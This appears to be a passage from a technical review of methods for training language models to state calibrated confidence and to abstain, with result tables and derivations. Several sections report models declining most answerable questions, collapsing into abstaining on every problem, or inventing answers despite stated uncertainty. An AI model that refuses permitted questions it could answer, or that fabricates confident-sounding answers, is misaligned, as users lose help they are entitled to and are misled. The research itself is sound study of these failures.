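On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower overconfidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and stated 62.1% confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.235, so RLCR's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lowered the score by only about another 0.025. On 500 new questions of the modified kind, the ECE was higher, at 0.08, but the AUROC rose to 0.80. Missing paragraphs probably made many of the errors easier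 to foresee.

The average ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets conceals large differences between them.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE before training | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
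| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Calibration was best on TriviaQA, where accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA, and worst on the datasets with the lowest and highest accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration much worse. Damani and colleagues point out that the correctness-only model's low ECE there was a coincidence, because it stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer and the questions happened to be easy.

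The RLCR model's errors must have been mostly underconfidence on CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfidence on SimpleQA. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 91%, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30. The same reasoning applies in reverse to SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%. These limits put the model's average confidence between 61% and 79% on CommonsenseQA and between 22% and 46% on SimpleQA. Its confidence therefore fell by between 15 and 57 points on the harder dataset, while its accuracy fell by 79. The model had learned to do more than report its average success rate in training, but it didn't lower its confidence enough for such a large change in difficulty.

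One SimpleQA question asks who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The RLCR model invented a name and gave it 25% confidence, with a note that the name was not well known in the field. The correctness-only model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The lower confidence helps anyone who uses it, but the RLCR model still invented a name, as Kalai and colleagues warn can happen.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence was self-consistent, which requires no labels. If a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in the different answers it gives across repeated runs should add up to at most 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On the other datasets they often exceeded 100%, though by less than after training on correctness alone.

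### How much the reward contributes

RLCR prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty in writing before it states a confidence, so some of the gain might come from the extra reasoning. Damani and colleagues tested this by telling the trained model to skip the analysis. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets, while the average response on HotpotQA shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement and the written analysis for a smaller part.

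They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. When they later told this model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, the ECE was 0.31. This fits the theory that a model trained with a single threshold learns little more than which side of the threshold it is on. In another variant, they applied the Brier penalty to the finished correctness-only model, but only to its analysis and confidence. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

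The size of the benefit depended on the starting model. RLCR lowered the HotpotQA ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B, where the AUROC was just 0.58. An ECE of 0.03 is therefore the method's best result rather than a typical one.

When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems and tested it on three sets of mathematics questions, the classifiers did better than RLCR. RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness-only model's own stated confidence, but the classifiers' AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67. On five datasets outside mathematics, RLCR had the higher AUROC, at 0.60 compared with 0.55 and 0.57 for the classifiers.

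Lee and Lee (2026) found the same pattern in *RL-ARC* when they retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics. In mathematics, an external estimator ranked answers better than RLCR, with AUROCs of 0.72 against 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 against 0.76 for Qwen3-8B. Outside mathematics, RLCR ranked them better, with 0.54 against 0.51 and 0.66 against 0.57. Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR might transfer better: the model reasons about its uncertainty, it can use the same internal representations for answering and judging, and its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve. The third reason fits Ni and colleagues' finding that a companion transferred better when its training included responses from early in the run.

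### The accuracy lost after a supervised warm-up

After RLCR training on mathematics, the model's written analyses were generic and rarely referred to specific solution steps. Damani and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning the model on 500 examples before reinforcement learning. Each example paired one of the model's own solutions with an analysis of it by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

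This warm-up improved the model's confidence estimates. In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.08 and AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifiers. On the other datasets, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer.

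Accuracy rose to 49.8% when the prompt included one more sentence, which told the model not to write arbitrary numbers in answer to non-mathematical questions. But ECE also rose, to 0.21, and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, so part of the apparent gain in confidence disappeared along with the formatting errors. Training on a narrow set of questions had damaged the way the model answered others, which a calibration score alone could miss.

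### Three ways to train confidence on mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared three strategies.

*Threshold in the prompt.* The prompt gave a random threshold and the matching penalty for errors. The model hardly responded to the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where abstaining can't help, so its accuracy was often lower than with ordinary training. At a threshold of 1, where it should have answered only if certain, it still made errors. Wu and colleagues blame the random thresholds, which they say made the reward too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

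*Stated confidence.* The model stated a probability with each answer and, in the main version, received the same reward as in RLCR.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward that a response will earn. The critic minimises the squared error of its predictions, so when the reward is for correctness, it is in effect trained on the Brier score. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the end of the response as the confidence estimate. The critic is therefore an external estimator that ordinary training produces as a by-product.

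The researchers tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and measured calibration with smooth ECE, which averages over neighbouring confidence values instead of sorting answers into bins. For comparison, they asked several larger models, which they had not trained, for their confidence. They then tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA without further training.

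| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Smooth ECE | AUROC | Brier | SimpleQA accuracy | Smooth ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.599 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.518 | – | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.161 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 |
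| Critic value | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 0.141 | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 0.387 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 |

The method clearly worked in mathematics. It did not reduce accuracy, and the small trained Qwen model separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 did. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.208, barely better than the 0.218 it would have had by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. The Qwen model scored 0.161, while stating its own average accuracy would have given 0.239. On the easier problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the Qwen model had a smooth ECE of 0.032 and an AUROC of 0.955.

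The choice of scoring rule affected which errors the model avoided. Wu and colleagues' bounded version of the logarithmic score gave a lower AUROC on BeyondAIME (0.854) than their Brier version. But averaged over all abstention thresholds, it improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more.

They also had the model attach a confidence to each step of a solution. The steps weren't labelled, so they combined the step confidences into one and scored it against the final answer. Multiplying them led to overconfidence in individual steps, because ten steps at 80% give a product of only 11%, which is a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution even if each 80% is far too high. Using the lowest step confidence instead raised the AUROC for steps from 0.74 to 0.79. A reward can therefore calibrate the confidence it scores while leaving the components of that confidence miscalibrated.

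### Testing the claim of a transferable skill

Training reduced smooth ECE on SimpleQA from 0.821 to 0.459, but the model was right on only 5.8% of the questions. If it had given the same answers and stated 0% confidence every time, its ECE and Brier score would both have been about 0.06. Even stating 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the trained model's 0.341. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the SimpleQA results that they trained a "transferable 'meta-skill'" of calibration that is independent of factual knowledge.

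Training also improved the model's choices about when to abstain. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model made the right choice if it abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%. It chose correctly on 54% of the questions, up from 14% before training, but abstaining on every question would have been correct on 94%.

They stress that the trained model's calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but matching Gemini here is not much of an achievement. Gemini's accuracy of 54.5% and its calibration error of 0.451 add up to almost exactly 1, which suggests that it stated nearly 100% confidence on almost every question.

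The better evidence for transfer is the rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704, since a model can't raise its AUROC merely by lowering its confidence everywhere. Something the model learned in mathematics helped it recognise which of its factual answers were more likely to be right. The critic had a slightly higher AUROC on SimpleQA, 0.734, but its smooth ECE there was 0.665, compared with 0.061 in mathematics. In both cases, the ranking of answers transferred much better than the probabilities.

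Even the ranking did not transfer reliably in other experiments. After Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RLCR, its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.52. Lee and Lee retrained Qwen3-8B with a version of Wu and colleagues' method that combines the confidence stated during the reasoning. On six datasets outside mathematics, ECE fell slightly, from 0.34 before training to 0.31, and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With RLCR, AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.66. The evidence supports some transfer of discrimination in some models, but not a general skill of calibration.

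### How near the optimum a run has to get

Part of the shortfall occurs within the training domain, where the proofs should apply most directly. Błasiok and colleagues show how much calibration error can remain when training has almost, but not completely, minimised a proper loss. They consider small, gradual relabellings of a model's confidence, and define the gap as the largest reduction in the Brier score that any of them could achieve. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error (smCE), which looks for a gradual pattern in the errors:

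$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-f)\,\eta(f)\bigr]$$

Here f is the confidence, v is the outcome, and η is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than f does. Their main theorem is

$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

The first inequality has a short proof. Suppose that some pattern η gives an average of β in the formula for smCE. Shift every confidence from f to f + βη(f), cutting off any value below 0 or above 1. The Brier score then changes by at most

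$$-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(f)^2\bigr] \le -\beta^2$$

so the shift lowers the Brier score by at least β². If no gradual relabelling can lower the score by more than a small amount, the calibration error must be small too.

But because the theorem bounds the square of the smooth calibration error, its guarantee is weak near the optimum. If a relabelling could still improve the Brier score by 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.03, training has to bring the possible improvement below 0.0009.

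The same arithmetic weakens the incentive to correct overconfidence in reinforcement learning. A model that overstates every probability by 10 percentage points loses 0.01 of reward per answer on average. At 50% confidence, the reward for a right answer is 1.0 higher than for a wrong one. The reward for removing the last few percentage points of overconfidence is therefore small compared with the variation in reward from one response to the next.

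The gap also has to be small on new questions. Błasiok and colleagues use this requirement to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their loss on the training images had almost no room to fall, but a simple adjustment to their predicted probabilities would have lowered their loss on new images.

### Numbers the model never tries

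For a model that writes its confidence as text, relabelling means writing "60%" where it used to write "90%". Reinforcement learning can teach this only if the model sometimes writes the lower number during training, because it can reinforce only what the model actually writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three open reasoning models answer a large set of mathematics questions, sampling ten responses to each question. All three models used a few high numbers most of the time, including on wrong answers, and stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

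They show how this slows learning. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes confidence value cᵢ, uᵢ the expected reward for writing it and J the average reward over all values. The strength with which training pushes the model towards or away from cᵢ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where ηᵢ is the model's raw score for that value. Suppose that an answer has a 40% chance of being right and that the model nearly always states 90%. Stating 40% would improve the expected Brier score by 0.25. If the model writes "40%" once in a thousand responses, the push towards it is 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025. If it writes "40%" one time in ten, the push is about 90 times stronger. With 32 responses to a question, a value that appears once in a thousand responses will be missing from about 97% of the groups.

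In Wang and colleagues' RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve and the model kept using few distinct confidence values. The finished model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Over eight mathematics tests, however, AUROC was higher after RLCR (0.82) than before any training (0.72).

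The starting model probably matters here too. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, starting from a version with no earlier training in reasoning or conversation. A third of their questions came with none of the necessary evidence. After training, the model's confidence values covered the whole range, with many between 40% and 80%.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and score each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each response's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right responses have a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which average to 0.6 across the 50 responses. They select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because otherwise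 61% of the targets would be 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence from all of the selected responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its own errors.

| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
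| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE outside mathematics but lowered the AUROC, so the model's confidence matched its accuracy better on average but distinguished less well between right and wrong answers. Adding RLCR reversed the drop in AUROC. Starting from CalibSFT improved both measures for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested, and average accuracy rose slightly. With CalibSFT and RLCR combined, the ECE outside mathematics was still 0.18, twice the figure for mathematics.

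*ConfTuner*, the supervised counterpart of these rewards, avoids part of the problem because its loss covers every confidence value the model might write, even those it never samples. But the loss weights each value by its probability, so a very unlikely value still gets only a tiny update, as in Wang and colleagues' formula. Supervision with fixed targets, as in CalibSFT, does not have this limitation.

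In Lee and Lee's RL-ARC, another approach to overconfidence, the model outputs one confidence for its reasoning, r, and another for its answer, q. RL-ARC adds an extra penalty to RLCR's reward, proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is right and to r² when it is wrong. This lowered the ECE outside mathematics from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

With the extra terms, a model also no longer maximises its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has an even chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = 0.4 and r = 0.2. Rewarding understatement can help a model that would otherwise be overconfident, but if training came close to the optimum, the model would be underconfident.

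### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that combining the two goals in one reward causes a conflict. Let φ be the confidence in a response, c its average over the model's responses, and ℓ a proper loss that compares c with the model's accuracy. They calculate how far the direction of training that raises accuracy agrees with the direction that lowers the calibration loss:

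$$\bigl\langle \nabla J_{\text{accuracy}},\ \nabla J_{\text{calibration}} \bigr\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\operatorname{Cov}(v,\varphi)$$

If the model is overconfident, lowering c reduces the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to c is positive. If correct responses also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the expression is negative. Making correct responses more common then raises average confidence, while the calibration loss pushes it down.

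This explanation of RLCR's behaviour is weaker than it seems. The calculation holds the model's accuracy fixed when deriving the calibration gradient, and it uses average confidence, whereas RLCR scores each response separately. At 90% confidence, RLCR's Brier penalty is far larger for a wrong response than for a right one, so both parts of the reward are higher for the right response.

Another explanation is that RLCR gives the model little incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Ma and colleagues compared RLCR on Qwen3-8B with correctness-only training that also required the model to state its confidence. RLCR was less accurate on the hardest tests, scoring 32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% against 28.3% on AIME 2025. On the three easier tests, it scored 1.6 to 3 points higher.

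Their own method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), rewards parts of the response separately. The reasoning and the answer receive the ordinary correctness reward. The confidence receives a penalty equal to its distance from a target. This target combines whether that response was correct with the share of correct answers among all sampled responses to the question. The share varies less than a single outcome, so including it makes the training signal less noisy.

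Averaged over five mathematics tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so its main advantage was in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, RLCR lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7%, while DCPO lowered it only to 31.4%.

DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose the target gives equal weight to its two parts, and the model gets a question right 60% of the time but can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. The target is then about 0.8 for 60% of the responses and 0.3 for the rest, so the model does best by always stating 0.8, even though its honest confidence would be 0.6. Separating the rewards protects the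 answers from the confidence training, but it doesn't make honest confidence optimal.

Other groups' results show that RLCR's cost in accuracy varies widely.

| Experiment | Model | Accuracy in training domain, correctness-only → RLCR | ECE in training domain | ECE in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
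| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | – |
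| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

The change in accuracy ranges from a gain of about one point to a loss of more than seven, and Ni and colleagues found a ten-point difference between RLCR and their companion's answering model. Wang and colleagues found that DCPO was no more accurate than RLCR and had an ECE of 0.32 outside mathematics, about the same as RLCR's 0.31. If the conflict between accuracy and calibration followed from the mathematics alone, it should not depend so much on the model and the details of training.

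The effect on ECE is more consistent, as RLCR lowered it in every row, both within the training domain and outside it. But outside the training domain, ECE never fell below 0.20, even in the HotpotQA experiment, where RLCR almost eliminated the error on questions like those used in training.

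## Whether abstention follows the model's chance of being right

RLCR lets whoever reads the stated confidence decide whether to rely on the answer. Abstention training has the model decide instead, which protects users who would ignore a percentage but makes the decision harder to check. A model could decline nine questions in ten without choosing the ones it is most likely to get wrong, or decline the same questions whether the penalty for an error is one point or a hundred.

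Moon lists three requirements for a model to follow a stated threshold t. Abstention must be a reply the model will actually give, the model must compare t with a probability of being right, and that probability must be informative, meaning higher for answers that turn out to be right. The abstention rate shows only whether the model will abstain. To test whether it applies the threshold, one can ask the same questions at higher values of t, because a model with settled beliefs should never decline a question at t = 0.5 and then answer it at t = 0.9. To test whether its choices are informed, one can compare the accuracy of the answers it gives with that of an equal number picked by another measure of confidence.

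### Teaching refusals by example and by reward

Early methods taught abstention with examples. *R-Tuning* (2023) fine-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters to express uncertainty about questions beyond their knowledge. Models trained with a variant that taught explicit refusals declined almost every question in sets of unanswerable questions, while models given ordinary fine-tuning declined few.

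Such training can make a model decline many questions it would have answered correctly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of R-Tuning as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each training question from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and made "I don't know" the target wherever none was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model was right 83% of the time. After this training, it declined 91% of the problems and got 2% right.

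TruthRL replaces the fixed targets with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Training compares responses to the same question, and an abstention scores above a wrong answer but below a right one. The reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourages it on questions the model can answer.

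Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG. Training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6% when the model could consult retrieved documents. A reward of −1 for abstentions as well as errors led to a higher accuracy, 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained and was wrong on 39.5% of the questions. On GSM8K, the model trained with TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% of the problems, and its error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

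The training carried over less well to MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Both trained models had a negative score (accuracy minus error rate) there, with and without documents, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They still did far better than the untrained models, which scored −0.51 or lower.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions with a reward of −0.5 or 0.5 for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is c, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + c)/2, so these rewards correspond to thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75.

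| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Models trained for different stakes abstain at different rates. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward works best, but they scored all three models with the neutral rule. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained on that rule scores 0.52 and the neutral one 0.49. Always abstaining would score 0.50, so the better model gains only 0.02 by answering some questions.

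### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for errors more widely. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, which sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ), or 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10. For each of six penalties, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles, about a third of them hard.

With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5% to 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, so it had evidently not lost its ability to solve them. Meanwhile, it kept declining more than 95% of the hard puzzles.

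On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B made about five fewer errors and gave one fewer right answer per 100 problems when trained with an error penalty of λ = 1 than with no penalty (λ = 0). At λ = 10, it made about nine fewer errors than with no penalty but gave 26 fewer right answers. That trade makes sense if each error loses ten points, because the λ = 10 model then scores about 0.35 points per problem, compared with 0.25 for the λ = 1 model and −0.25 for the model trained without a penalty.

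These specialised models also did better than an external threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a comparison model to state its confidence, as in RLCR, and withheld answers when that confidence fell below the threshold. It matched the specialised models when errors carried no penalty and scored lower when they did, especially when the penalty was high. Terven and colleagues had found the opposite, but their external selector was a trained classifier and their reinforcement learning used only 504 questions. A model can therefore learn to decide well when to abstain, at least when developers fix the penalty in advance and can check every answer exactly.

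A deployed model would usually need to handle more than one penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the specialised models. The average penalty is 3.6, so a model that ignores the stated penalty has an average score equal to its share of right answers minus 3.6 times its share of errors. It can do reasonably well by answering only when its chance of being right is above 78%, whatever the prompt states. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 scored slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. Wu and colleagues' earlier attempt at ByteDance to train with thresholds in the prompt failed in a similar way.

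The specialised models' abstentions also depend partly on chance. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the λ = 1 model each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong and malformed replies rose from 3% to 7%. They present this as an efficient way to recover right answers, but a user who keeps repeating a question will also get some of the wrong answers that abstention had prevented.

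### Why training can end in universal abstention

With λ = 20, the puzzle model abstained on every puzzle. This was a failure of training, because a model that never answers earns 0, while the λ = 10 model would earn 0.56 per puzzle under the λ = 20 penalty.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* explains how such a collapse happens. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention c and an error 0, so that the threshold is c. With c = 0.4, a model that solves 20% of its problems earns 0.2 per attempt and 0.4 per abstention. Training then favours abstention across the board before the model has learned which problems it can solve. As with confidence values that a model almost never writes, training can then barely reinforce the successes that remain. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities of success, abstention and error, and J the average reward. In a simple model with these three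 outcomes, the push towards success is

$$p_S\,(1-J), \qquad J = p_S + c\,p_F$$

If the model has reached 98% abstentions, 0.4% successes and 1.6% errors, the push is only about 0.0024.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the original model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows that this penalty permits collapse more readily than the simpler penalty on weight changes that theorists often substitute for it. The paper's main theorem concerns runs that start with a negative average reward, which a developer can see in the training log. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses λ, a model that attempts every question starts with a negative average reward when its accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).

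The proposed remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The logarithm of p_S falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the push back towards success stays strong. In the example, this push is about 0.6, roughly 250 times stronger than before.

This objective does not have quite the same optimum as the reward. If every attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability p, the share of attempts that maximises it is

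$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{1-c}{1-p}\right)$$

When p exceeds the threshold c, the model should always answer, as before. When p is below c, never answering would maximise the reward, but under the new objective the model should still answer sometimes. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it should answer 40% of the time. These answers prevent collapse, but some are wrong.

In a maze with a safe square that was easy to reach, models trained with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms at c = 0.4 learned within a few updates to go to that square every time. One of the algorithms gave the same result at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, but at 0.1 the model stopped using the safe square. On mathematics with c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on every training problem after standard training. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%.

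The researchers then trained a single four-billion-parameter model with five values of c, each paired with a written instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME problems, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect here than in the work of Mohamadi and colleagues. But the test used the same five instructions as the training, so it doesn't show that the model would follow an instruction asking for a different level of caution.

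The model also falls slightly short of the standard set by the most cautious instruction. Its error rate under the boldest instruction was 79.1%, so it solved at most 20.9% of problems there, and therefore at most 17.8% under the most cautious one. At best, about two thirds of the answers it gave under the most cautious instruction were right, below the 80% threshold. It earns at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 it would earn by always abstaining.

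GracefulRL solved more problems at a given error rate than RLCR and an external threshold did. Its training covered only mathematics, but the caution instructions also affected abstention on *AbstentionBench*. The F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. A standard Qwen3-4B assistant scored 0.59.

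### Rewards for declining unanswerable questions

A reward can also teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions without making it more likely to admit when it doesn't know an answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to decline questions with missing conditions or false premises and to explain the problem. The training used 4,600 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning on a set of questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the reply identified what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.

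The model's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and it correctly explained what was missing in 55.1% of these questions. Its refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. The test used the same kinds of question as the worked examples. On two unseen benchmarks, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 10 and 9 percentage points.

The reward shows what the model had to estimate. Let a be the chance that a question has an answer, p the chance that the model gets it right if it does, and r the reward for declining an unanswerable question. Abstaining pays more than answering when

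$$(1-a)\,r > a\,(1+p)$$

If the model is sure that a question has an answer, abstaining never improves its expected score, however small p is, because even a wrong answer scores one point more than admitting ignorance. The reward therefore trains the model to judge whether a question is answerable and discourages it from abstaining when it doesn't know the answer.

Removing the penalty for false refusals changes the right-hand side to ap. Even slight doubt about a question then justifies declining it when the model is likely to answer badly. When Liang and colleagues tried this, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, but false refusals rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. Training without unanswerable questions had the opposite effect. Accuracy was 67.5%, but the model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions.

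### How much a prompt can do

Prompting can produce some of this behaviour without training. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original three-billion-parameter model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. False refusals also rose, from 18.8% to 23.2%.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, designed a prompt for answerable factual questions. It asks the model to state its confidence, lists the points for each outcome and adds five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. To check whether each abstention was justified, they then asked the model for its best guess. These guesses show what share of would-be errors the model withheld and what share of right answers it still gave.

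With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. It got 35.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 53.3% under an ordinary prompt. It withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and kept 81% of those it would have got right. Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when unsure had less predictable effects. The share of questions answered dropped to 29% for GPT-5 mini and to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B.

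At equal coverage, using the full prompt to select which questions to decline worked better than using a threshold on stated confidence for Llama-3-8B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for confidence, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 25%, and the model became worse at separating errors from right answers. Asking for a confidence number seems to help the model decline selectively.

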